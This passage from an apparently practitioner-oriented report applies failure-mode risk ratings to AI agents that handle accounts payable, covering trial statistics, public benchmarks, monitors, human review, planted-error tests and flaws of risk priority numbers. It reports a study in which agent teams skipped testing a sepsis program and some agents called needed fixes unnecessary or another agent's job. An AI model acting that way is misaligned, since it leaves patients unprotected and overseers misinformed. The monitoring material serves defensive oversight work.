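Scoring systems can also understate how much worse a severe failure is than a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. Under their formula, an agent that commits a minor violation on 4 percent of tasks gets the same safety score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation on 1 percent. A severe violation thus counts as only four times as bad as a minor one, but in accounts payable it could easily be a thousand times as bad. Partly for this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score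 and treat it as a separate constraint.

The same caution applies to reassuring statements about typical errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined summaries of 100 hospital visits and concluded that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a hospital would also want to know how harmful the worst error could be.

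The remedy is to split a failure mode into separate worksheet rows whenever its effects fall into different severity classes. "Pays the wrong amount" could become one row for errors under $100 and another for errors over $10,000, each with its own severity and likelihood. The second row may have no recorded failures, but someone will still have to consider it.

### Counting failures

A count of failures means little without the exposure, the amount of work during which they could have happened. Six wrong payments might be terrible for a week but excellent for a year. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring exposure in miles, hours of work or tool calls (individual uses of a tool, such as looking up an order).

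They illustrate the point with self-driving cars in California, where four companies reported that test cars left autonomous mode 479 times between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2 percent a month, but Pan and colleagues could not distinguish that trend from no change once they allowed for the events coming in bunches. An agent's failures may also come in bunches. If a large supplier redesigns its invoices, the agent might misread 40 of them in a week after months without trouble.

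For most office work, the completed task is the best unit for error rates, because the clerk's errors can be counted the same way. Tool calls are better when tasks vary greatly in length. An agent that makes one serious error per 1,000 tool calls will make at least one in about 0.1 percent of tasks that need one call and 3.9 percent of tasks that need 40. Hours are better for an agent that watches a mailbox all day, since it could do something wrong even when it has no task.

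The easiest way to get data is to run the agent on old work. An accounts-payable team can give it last quarter's invoices, without the ability to make payments, and compare its results with the clerks' final decisions. Someone should check which was right when they differ, because some of the errors will be the clerks'. This check also provides error rates for the clerks' worksheet.

Ordinary invoices may include too few difficult cases. Pan and colleagues recommend testing these more heavily, for example with corrupted inputs or tools that stop responding. The team must then weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs in real work. Suppose badly scanned invoices make up 5 percent of real work, and the agent fails on 8 percent of them and 0.2 percent of the rest. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or about 0.6 percent. If half of the trial invoices were bad scans,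 the unweighted rate would be about 4 percent.

Counting task errors is also more useful once the agent is properly connected to the company's other systems. Boston and colleagues planted errors in some of their audit documents to see whether their monitors would react. The results looked the same with and without the errors, because faults in how the system had been put together hid every other effect. A count of task errors at that stage would have had little bearing on the finished system.

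### What a clean trial is worth

Suppose the agent handles 300 trial invoices without a failure. Its true failure rate is probably still above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The clean result is therefore reasonably compatible with any failure rate below about 1 percent, though it would be quite surprising at a higher rate.

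Statisticians shorten this calculation to the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 300 trials that is 1 percent, so the company could face up to 20 failures among its 2,000 invoices a month, even though it saw none in the trial. The actual number may be much lower, but a trial of this size can't establish that.

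A trial with a few failures is still useful, but the ceiling rises to about 4.7/n with one failure and 7.8/n with three. For 300 trials, those are 1.6 and 2.6 percent.

The table below gives a likelihood rating to each of several example bands of failure rates. A team may use other bands, but it should write down the rate each rating stands for. The last column applies the rule of three to the top of each band.

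| O | Failures per task | At 2,000 tasks a month | Clean trials needed to justify the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | More than 5% | More than 100 | None |
| 7–8 | 1% to 5% | 20 to 100 | 60 |
| 5–6 | 0.1% to 1% | 2 to 20 | 300 |
| 3–4 | 0.01% to 0.1% | One every five months, up to 2 a month | 3,000 |
| 1–2 | Less than 0.01% | Fewer than one every five months | 30,000 |

A sensible default is to base the rating on the ceiling, not the observed rate. By that standard, a clean trial of 300 invoices gets a 6. A 2 would require 30,000 clean invoices, or 15 months of work at this company, and the model would probably change before then. So the team can rarely show by testing that a catastrophic failure is unlikely enough to ignore. It usually has more success making the failure less severe, for instance by asking the bank to cap payments.

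The rule applies to each row separately. If 300 invoices produced six late payments and no payments to the wrong account, the agent's rate of wrong-account payments could still be 1 percent. The rule also assumes that the trial resembles later work, which isn't true if an attacker chooses when to act, and that someone notices every failure, which isn't true if some failures can't be observed.

### Repeated runs

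An agent with a 98 percent success rate per run has only about an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of completing ten independent runs without a failure. If the agent processes ten invoices a year from one supplier, that supplier has nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one mistake that year.

As with agents that check each other, failures on repeated runs often aren't independent. One agent might have a 2 percent chance of misreading any invoice, while another might read 98 percent of invoices correctly every time and misread the rest every time. Either agent has about an 82 percent chance of reading ten randomly chosen invoices without error. If each instead reads one randomly chosen invoice ten times, the first still has an 82 percent chance of getting all ten readings right, but the second has a 98 percent chance because its result never changes. Rerunning the task would therefore expose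 many of the first agent's errors but none of the second's.

Real agents seem to fall in between. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every run had been a coin toss, the agent would have succeeded every time on only about one task in 64.

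Failures can also cluster in time, as with the supplier that redesigned its invoices. At the same average failure rate, clustering raises the chance of ten correct invoices in a row above 82 percent, but it also raises the chance that several invoices go wrong together.

Repeated runs on the same task can make the rule of three give too low a ceiling on the failure rate. Running 60 invoices five times each gives 300 results, but if the agent tends to do the same thing with the same invoice, those results provide little more information about the failure rate than 60 trials would. The ceiling is then closer to 5 percent than to 1 percent. Testing more invoices is a better way to estimate how often the agent fails, though repeated runs are useful for checking whether its behaviour is stable.

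Rabanser and colleagues measured this stability for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research and file-handling problems and 26 simulated airline customer service requests, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They scored the model's stability on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on four runs out of five scores 0.36.

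Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over the two years, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also alter the outcome. Stronger models have come out since, and two sets of tasks are a narrow sample. But the results are a good reason to repeat some trial tasks, and to reword the instructions in a few of them, before trusting an average.

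This also matters when reading developers' claims, because some benchmarks count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. An agent with a 60 percent chance on each of five independent attempts would succeed at least once 99 percent of the time, but on all five only 8 percent of the time. A company that pays each invoice once should ask for the success rate on a single attempt. If it needs to rely on the agent every time, it should also ask how often the agent succeeds on all five attempts.

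### What public measurements can supply

Looking up published figures takes less effort than running trials, and METR's time horizons are among the best known. METR times human experts on a task, has agents attempt it, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's success from the experts' time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on hard tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

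These figures can't be converted into likelihood ratings for accounts payable. An agent that fails half the time would get a 10 on any sensible scale, and so would one that fails a fifth of the time, which is the strictest level METR reports. GPT-5's horizon fell from 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success to 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

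Short tasks are also a weak point because the time a person needs is almost no guide to how hard a task is for an AI when that time is between about two and 30 minutes, as Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Most steps in accounts payable fall within that range. In a separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time hardly changed.

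METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, being mainly software tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google found for their own internal work. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Tasks that depend on judgement show a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In accounts payable, agents are most likely to fall short of their benchmark results when estimating unbilled costs.

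The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. Its 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent by July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

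A failure rate of 59 percent on freelance projects is a poor guide to how often an agent would fail at matching invoices, which is far more routine. The index does not distinguish a slightly ugly logo from a building plan that would get someone hurt. Scores also depend on the set-up. The agent behind the July result had a second agent criticising its work and a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals.

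The index's developers tried replacing the human judges with AI ones, which overstated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold and another model's about two and a half times. A team that lets a model mark its trial invoices could easily rate the likelihood of failure too low, so people should mark at least a sample.

Public measurements are most useful for deciding which agents to test and when to test again. Capabilities are changing so fast that a trial from last year may make current agents look worse than they are. The ratings themselves are better based on tests like those run by Epoch AI, a research group that tried agents on work its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and held them to the standards it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average.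 A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the group's standard for an employee.

### Converting a hospital study into ratings

Studies from the same sector are more useful than general benchmarks, but few contain all the information needed to rate severity and likelihood. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of AI summaries of medical records. Only six analysed the models' failures, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

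A more recent study, *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026), does provide error rates for both models and people. It compared physicians' and language models' ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Records by GPT-5.1, a model that is now about a year old, had an average of 2.31 errors, compared with 1.38 for physicians' records. The table breaks these errors down, and its last two columns estimate how many records contain at least one error of a given kind, assuming that errors are distributed randomly across records.

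| Error | GPT-5.1, per record | Physicians, per record | GPT-5.1, records affected | Physicians, records affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1.45 | 0.68 | 77% | 49% |
| Inaccuracy | 0.62 | 0.42 | 46% | 34% |
| Fabrication | 0.24 | 0.28 | 21% | 24% |

Every rate in the table is far above 5 percent, so every row gets a likelihood rating of 10, for both the physicians and the model. These identical ratings hide the most useful finding, that the model leaves out about twice as much as the physicians do but invents no more. A hospital that produces 500 such records a month could expect about 725 omissions from the model and 340 from its physicians. The worksheet should therefore show the measured rate next to the rating, at least when the team is comparing an agent with a person.

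For severity, the hospital could borrow the two categories used in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026), a study at a Japanese hospital. It classified 19 false statements in AI-written discharge summaries as major if they affected diagnosis or treatment and minor otherwise. Ten were major, including five of the six outright fabrications.

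A major error fits the critical class, so it might get a severity rating of 8, and a minor one might get a 3. Applying the Japanese proportions to the model's fabrications gives 0.20 major and 0.04 minor fabrications per record. The major fabrications become one row, with S = 8 and O = 10. The minor ones become another, with S = 3 and O = 8, because about 4 percent of records would contain one.

This is only a first estimate. It combines two hospitals, two kinds of document and different AI systems. With only six fabrications, the true share of major ones could be anywhere from about 36 percent to nearly 100 percent. The share of major omissions is even harder to estimate, because the Japanese study recorded only one omission, which was major. Before relying on these numbers, a hospital should ask its own clinicians to grade a sample of its records.

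The category "major" is also too broad for a poisoning ward, because it covers both an unnecessary blood test and an invented antidote dose that kills the patient. The fatal dose needs its own row with a severity of 10. Its likelihood can't be estimated from the published rates, and even if 300 records contained no such error, five a month could still occur at this hospital.

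## Rating detection: what would catch the failure, and whether in time

A fault in a factory does little harm until the product ships, so manufacturers rate detection (D) by how likely their inspections are to find the fault before then. But an AI agent that pays invoices by itself can send a mistaken payment to the bank within seconds, and even a perfect check that evening comes too late. An agent's detection rating therefore has to cover both whether a person or an automated check would find the failure and whether either would stop it before it did harm.

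### What the factory scale assumes

VDA, the German car industry's association, wrote the 2019 handbook jointly with AIAG. VDA QMC's slides on the draft, *New global FMEA standard* (2018), include a detection scale for manufacturing. A fault gets a 10 if no inspection method exists, a 9 if inspectors only audit a random sample, and an 8 if detection depends on a person looking, touching or listening further down the line. It gets a 2 only if a proven control at the workstation stops the error before it produces a defective part, and a 1 if the design of the part or the tooling makes the defect physically impossible.

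Rowzee (2020), in *Understanding AIAG-VDA's FMEA Process and Approach*, explains that the published handbook's detection rating depends on how capable a check is and when in the process it catches the problem. But every check on the scale happens before shipment.

Much of this scale suits agents. An agent without access to the bank can't release a payment, so that failure deserves a 1. The scale's poor ratings for human inspection are also worth keeping. The whole scale works for an agent that only drafts emails, because a clerk reads each draft before it is sent, and sending is equivalent to shipment. Once the agent sends its own emails, a mistake is more like a fault in a car that is already on the road.

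### Monitoring and system response

Car makers had to deal with that case too, since nobody can inspect a sensor as it fails at motorway speed. The 2019 handbook therefore added a supplement called FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), and SAE added a version to its own standard in 2021. VDA (2025) describes it as the usual seven-step procedure with extra attention to what happens while the customer is using the vehicle.

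ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* explains that the supplement changes all three ratings. Frequency (F) replaces likelihood and covers how often the cause arises in use. Monitoring (M) replaces detection and covers how likely the system is to detect the cause in use. Severity covers how serious the consequences are after the system has responded. For example, a car that detects a fault in its brakes might limit its own speed, so the driver has a slow journey instead of a crash.

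A response counts only if it comes before the harm. The time available is the fault tolerant time interval, and the time the system needs to detect the fault and respond is the fault handling time interval. The handbook's first printing confused the two. AIAG (2020) corrected the definition of the fault tolerant interval from the maximum to the minimum time a malfunction can last before a hazardous event occurs, assuming no safety mechanism acts. If monitoring and response don't both fit within that minimum, M is 10, the same as with no monitoring.

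Deciding when harm begins takes judgement. Car engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), they rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard starts. In accounts payable, harm could begin when the money leaves the company, when the wrong recipient withdraws it, or when the unpaid supplier stops delivering. The first is the safest choice, because the company can't count on getting the money back.

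### One reversible and one irreversible action

The table applies the supplement to two of the agent's tasks. The company in this example blocks all payments to a new bank account for 24 hours.

| | Enter new bank details | Release the payment run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | One digit of the account number is wrong | Agent releases last week's list again |
| Harm begins | When the company pays the account | When the bank carries out the instruction |
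| Time available | At least 24 hours | Seconds |
| Monitor | Every hour, a program compares new accounts with the confirmed requests | A clerk compares the bank statement with the ledger the next morning |
| Response | Program blocks the account | Clerk asks suppliers to return the money |
| Time needed | About an hour at most | About a day |
| M | 3 | 10 |

The clerk may be the more reliable of the two monitors, since a duplicated payment run is hard to miss on a bank statement. The clerk's check still gets a 10 because the money has already gone by then. The check needs to happen before the release, for example through a program that refuses to send the bank any list it has already paid. M might then fall to 2 or 3, although the agent would be just as likely to make the mistake.

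The bank details get a good rating only because of the 24-hour wait. Without it, most errors would still sit harmlessly in the supplier file for days, but the agent might enter one five minutes before a payment run. The minimum time available would then be five minutes, and the hourly check would often run too late to catch the error. A team that used the average time available would not notice this problem.

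A good monitor can also justify a lower severity rating, within limits. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* notes that a response may remove an effect completely or only reduce it. Ansys's FMEA software uses the severity of the reduced effect to set priorities when M is 1, meaning that detection and response always work. This condition is sensible because a wrong account number that slips past the hourly check does as much harm as it would have without the check.

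As VDA points out, the supplement doesn't make malfunctions rarer, and it can't find risks from operating states that nobody has identified. Its wording is also hard to apply. In the 2018 draft, M is 6 if the system or driver detects and responds to the fault in "many" operating conditions, 5 for "very many" and 4 for "most".

### A detection scale for agents

Percentages are easier to agree on than "many" and "very many". The scale below keeps the name D but uses the supplement's deadline, so a failure counts as caught only if someone or something stops it by then. The likelihood ratings from trials and logs can serve as the frequency rating because they already describe the agent in use.

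| D | Failures stopped in time | Possible example | Planted errors needed, all caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Clerk finds the payment on the bank statement | None |
| 8–9 | Under 50% | Clerk checks one invoice in 20 before payment | None |
| 6–7 | 50% to 80% | Clerk approves payments from the agent's summary | 5 |
| 4–5 | 80% to 95% | Clerk compares each payment with the invoice and order | 14 |
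| 2–3 | Over 95% | Program blocks any payment to an account not on file | 59 |
| 1 | Failure can't happen | Agent has no access to the bank | None, but test the permissions |

The examples are guesses until the team measures them. The last column gives the smallest test that would support each rating with 95 percent confidence, using the same reasoning as for clean trials.

The detection rating applies to a failure and its controls together, so the same check can be rated 2 for one failure and 10 for another. For example, a program that compares account numbers will stop a payment to the wrong account but not a payment of the wrong amount.

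### What each kind of check can catch

Exact checks are short programs that compare one thing with another, such as an invoice total with the sum of its lines. They are fast and use little computing power, so they can run before every action, and their accuracy doesn't drop with repetition. But they only test the rule someone wrote. If a fraudster has already persuaded the company to change a supplier's account on file, a check against that file will pass a payment to the fraudster.

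A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish evident failures, which monitoring reveals, from hidden ones, which people discover only when they test the function or need it. A crash in a duplicate-payment check is a hidden failure, because a working check also raises no alarms when there are no duplicates.

A check can itself fail, and *DPN -- Dependability Priority Numbers* (2020) includes this possibility in a calculation for a brake warning contact. The contact fails dangerously ten times per billion hours, and a monitor with 90 percent coverage detects nine of those failures. The tenth goes undetected, and so do the other nine if the monitor has failed. Similarly, a payment check that catches 90 percent of errors when working, but is out of action 5 percent of the time, catches 85.5 percent overall. The worksheet should have a separate row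 for the check's own failure.

Statistical monitors flag anything unusual, such as an invoice five times a supplier's normal amount. They can catch failures that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they miss errors that look ordinary, such as a payment of the normal amount to the wrong account. They also miss errors that happen every time, because a constant error becomes part of what the monitor treats as normal.

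Boston and colleagues set most of their statistical monitors to flag any value at least two standard deviations from the average in the worrying direction. If the values follow a bell curve, each monitor will flag about 2.3 percent of normal cases, or 46 false alarms a month for 2,000 invoices. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would remove nearly all of these, but in a small batch it can prevent the monitor from flagging anything. Among ten documents, none can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from the batch average, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation. Boston and colleagues' runs had about ten documents each, which may be why a monitor with a threshold of three found nothing in 220 runs.

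A second AI model can check things that rules and averages can't, such as whether a reply answers the supplier's question. It may miss the same errors as the first model, so the team should give it the original invoice, not just the first agent's account of it, and test it on errors the first agent actually made. Some developers also have one model read another's written reasoning, which is mainly useful for detecting deception.

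False alarms limit the value of any automatic check that flags items for a person to review. Suppose 40 of 2,000 invoices are wrong, and a checking model flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the correct ones. It will produce 32 true alarms and 98 false ones. A clerk who finds that three out of four alarms are false may soon start dismissing them quickly, and so miss some of the 32 errors the model flagged.

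### What a human reviewer adds

People know things that no program does, such as a clerk who remembers that a supplier closed its Leeds office last year. But approving an agent's work is a poor way to use that knowledge. If the agent is right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything without thinking will be right 49 times out of 50. Reviewers can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. They can also develop approval fatigue, checking less carefully as requests pile up, and an attacker may try to exploit both.

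The time set aside for review gives a rough idea of how much checking is possible. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 approvals a month take about 17 hours. Opening the invoice, the order and the delivery record might take three minutes per approval, or 100 hours a month. If the company has set aside 17 hours, the reviewer is probably reading only the agent's summary, whatever the written procedure requires.

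A reviewer's miss rate depends on the task, the screen and the workload, so a figure from another workplace is weak evidence for a D rating. The team can test its own reviewers instead. To measure automation bias, it can give two groups similar faulty invoices and show only one group the agent's answer before they decide. To measure fatigue, it can compare how many errors reviewers catch in the first and last half-hours of a session. Until it has those results, the factory scale's rating of 8 for human inspection is a reasonable starting point.

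The team can also have the reviewer type in the last four digits of the supplier's account from the original letter instead of clicking "approve", so that they have to look at the letter. If exact checks clear the routine invoices, the reviewer might have 100 unusual ones to examine instead of 2,000.

### Teams of agents check less

People who don't have time to check everything may be tempted to give the job to more agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a software project among eight coders. One project was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much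 to favour one goal over the other.

The teams' programs usually missed more sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

Part of the reason seems to be that each coder looked after its own piece. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient records, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients. Some agents said that the fix was another agent's job or that it wasn't needed. On average across the models, a team member noticed the harm in only 27 percent of sepsis runs. In a second project, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the figure was 7 percent.

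Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every coder its own reviewer, having the coders review each other, and sending everything to the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

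On the sepsis project, whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between teams and single agents, but on the recommender it accounted for only 16 percent. These behaviours weren't assigned at random, so even the larger figure doesn't prove they caused the gap, and all the models came from one company. Still, a team shouldn't lower a D rating just because each of its agents has a reviewer. In accounts payable, one person or agent should follow a sample of invoices from arrival to payment and have the authority to stop the payment run.

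### The escape rate

Likelihood and detection together determine how many failures get through. The escape rate is the share of tasks in which a failure occurs and no control catches it in time:

escape rate = p × (1 − d)

Here p is the share of tasks the agent fails, and d is the share of those failures that the controls stop in time. If an agent fails 2 percent of tasks and the controls stop 80 percent of the failures in time, the escape rate is 0.02 × (1 − 0.80), or 0.4 percent. With 2,000 tasks a month, the agent fails 40 and eight of those failures escape.

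Every step between flagging an error and fixing it reduces d. Suppose a check flags 95 percent of wrong payments, clerks act on 90 percent of the flags, and 94 percent of their actions come before the money leaves. Then d is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.94, or about 80 percent. Someone using only the 95 percent figure would expect two escapes a month instead of eight.

An agent that fails less often can still have a higher escape rate. Say a new model halves the failure rate to 1 percent, mostly by eliminating obvious mistakes. The remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and reviewers may have relaxed because the agent is usually right, so d drops from 80 to 50 percent. The escape rate then rises from 0.4 to 0.5 percent, or from eight tasks a month to ten, so the team has to remeasure d whenever it measures p.

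### Why two checks are not twice as good

The company could add a second check that also catches 80 percent of failures. If the two checks missed failures independently, an average of 1.6 of the 40 monthly failures would escape both (0.2 × 0.2 × 40).

Now suppose neither check can catch one failure in ten, perhaps because both rely on the same forged invoice. To catch 80 percent overall, each check must catch eight-ninths of the other failures. Together, the checks then miss all of the uncatchable failures and one eighty-first of the rest, or about 11 percent of the total. That leaves 4.4 escapes a month, nearly three times as many as simple multiplication gives. If the second check misses exactly what the first one misses, all eight still escape.

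The correct combined miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the failures that the first one missed. In this example, the second check misses 20 percent of all failures but 56 percent of those that get past the first. Testing a second check therefore means collecting the failures that the first one missed and counting how many the second one finds.

Event tree analysis is a convenient way to set this out. It starts with one failure and branches at each check, according to whether the check works or fails. Of 40 failures, the first check stops 32. On average, the second stops 3.6 of the other eight, and 4.4 reach the supplier. VDA considers such calculations impossible for most software because reliable failure probabilities don't exist. They are easier to estimate for an agent, because a company can run it on thousands of old invoices and count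 the failures, though the counts hold only within the operating envelope.

### Planting known errors

A team can't measure d from the errors its controls catch, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It can get around this by planting errors and counting how many of them someone or something stops. A workable test for accounts payable has these steps:

1. Collect mistakes the agent made in trials, and put similar ones into correct invoices and payment lists.
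2. Have someone outside the review team keep a secret list of them.
3. Mix them into ordinary work, with a separate block that prevents the bank from paying any of them.
4. Record whether each control reacted, who responded, and whether the response came before the payment would have gone out.
5. Remove whatever is left, and calculate d separately for each failure mode.

The planted errors should be real mistakes the agent has made, because invented ones are often too easy to catch. A reviewer who spots every invoice for $1 million may still miss a plausible estimate that is 3 percent too high. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers will be much more alert than usual if one invoice in five has one. With ten planted errors among 2,000 invoices a month, the test would be hard to notice, but planting 50 would take five months.

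Suppose reviewers catch 40 of those 50. The best estimate of d is 80 percent, but with a sample this size the true figure could plausibly be from 67 to 89 percent. If the agent fails on 2 percent of tasks, reviewers would miss between 4 and 13 failures a month. Using the cautious end of the range, as with likelihood, gives a D of 6 or 7.

### An experiment in which the planted errors disappeared

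Boston and colleagues' audit experiment is a warning about what such a test may find. They created ten files, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional manufacturing companies. For 100 of the companies, they also made a second version of the files with one planted error, such as a wrong total, mismatched quantities or dates out of order. The errors had four levels of difficulty. An AI system processed each version once, for a total of 220 runs. Monitors examined the system's records of each run and produced 10,453 findings.

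| What the monitor checked | Findings | Severity | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether extracted data matched the document | 10,057 | Marginal | System treated every document as an invoice |
| Two other measures of unusual documents within a run | 79 | Marginal | Variation between documents |
| Whether one processing stage took an unusual share of the time | 74 | Marginal | Variation in processing |
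| Whether a run extracted less data than other runs | 23 | Critical | Variation in extraction |
| Whether the system processed every listed document | 220 | Critical | Fault in the simulator |

The planted errors did not show up in these findings, mainly because the system used its invoice template even on bank statements, which produced about 46 findings in every run. The step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, so it reported "pass" every time. Boston and colleagues wanted to see what monitoring could achieve in a system at that stage. The monitoring located both defects, but it would deserve a detection rating of 10 for accounting errors.

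The sorting rules cut human review 43-fold by sending people only the 243 critical findings. But 220 of those came from a fault in the simulator, which counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system and so listed 20 documents in each run instead of 10. Without those 220 findings, people would have had to examine only 23 out of 10,233, a 445-fold cut.

Neither number measures how much harm the reviewers would have prevented. Boston and colleagues did not test whether the reduced review would still catch the planted errors, and they could have measured little because those errors were not visible in the findings. Time saved is not enough to judge a rule, because discarding every finding would save even more. A fairer test would report both the share of planted errors that reached a person and the share of findings that person had to read.

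The rules also sorted findings by severity alone, although the full method includes probability and exposure (how widely a failure spreads). So all 10,057 findings caused by the wrong template went to automatic tracking, even though that defect affected every run and had to be fixed before the system could do its job. A rule that also sent people one example of each recurring finding would have alerted them to the defect and added only a few minutes of reading.

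Before measuring d, an accounts-payable team can look for this kind of problem by giving each check one obvious error, such as a payment to an account that doesn't exist. If the check misses it, the check may not be receiving the data it needs, and planting subtler errors would waste time until someone fixes the problem.

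## Combining the ratings: what is wrong with the risk priority number and what can replace it

Teams traditionally multiply each row's severity, likelihood and detection ratings to get a risk priority number (RPN). Reliability engineers have criticised this method since at least the early 1990s. Most of their criticisms matter more for delegation than for repairs, because a misleading RPN could determine whether a task is delegated at all, rather than just change which repair comes first.

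### Why ranks don't multiply

The basic objection to the risk priority number is that it multiplies ratings, which are ranks and only put things in order. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, compares ranks with other kinds of numbers. Degrees Fahrenheit, unlike ranks, are evenly spaced, so subtracting one temperature from another makes sense. Dividing them doesn't, because the zero is arbitrary. The number 80 is twice 40, but 80°F and 40°F are about 27 and 4 in Celsius. Multiplication and division need both even spacing and a true zero, which money and failure rates have but severity, likelihood and detection ratings don't.

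Doubling either the likelihood rating or the detection rating doubles the RPN, even though the two changes can increase the risk by very different amounts. On the scales suggested earlier for agents, raising the likelihood rating from 4 to 8 can mean 50 times as many failures (5 percent of tasks instead of 0.1 percent). Raising the detection rating from 4 to 8 might mean that only five times as many failures get past the controls (60 percent instead of 12 percent).

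Factory scales have the same problem. Brennan's (2017) doctoral dissertation, *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, reproduces the car industry's older likelihood scale, on which a rating of 2 means one failure in 150,000 and a rating of 4 means one in 2,000. Doubling the rating from 2 to 4 therefore represents a 75-fold increase in the failure rate.

### Ties, gaps and jumps

Three ratings from 1 to 10 can combine in 1,000 ways, but their products take only 120 different values. As many as 24 combinations can share one RPN, and they may have little else in common.

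Wheeler gives the example of an RPN of 360, which 15 combinations of ratings produce. One is a hazardous fault that affects about one vehicle in three, with a moderately high chance that engineers will catch it before production (severity 10, occurrence 9, detection 4). Another is a flaw in fit and finish that is just as common but can't be caught at the design stage (4, 9, 10). A score of 360 out of 1,000 also ranks higher than it sounds, because 862 of the 1,000 possible combinations score lower.

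William Levinson's review of the 2019 car industry handbook in Quality Digest gives a similar example, in which severity, occurrence and detection ratings of 10, 8 and 3 produce the same RPN, 240, as ratings of 3, 8 and 10. In accounts payable, the first set could describe an agent that overwrites every supplier's bank details and releases the payments, and the second an agent that saves replies in the wrong folder. On the scales for agents, each failure could happen up to 100 times in a month of 2,000 tasks. Controls would stop more than 95 percent of the first kind and none of the second, so the RPN would rank up to five catastrophes a month as equal to up to 100 misfiled replies.

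Bowles's *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes two more faults: gaps in the scale and uneven sensitivity to small changes. Brennan reports that about 88 percent of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur as an RPN, and that across all combinations of ratings the average is 166, the median is 105, and only 6 percent score above 500. The gaps make it hard to tell how much an improvement is worth. A fall from 700 to 648 looks much bigger than a fall from 81 to 80, but each is a single step down to the next possible value.

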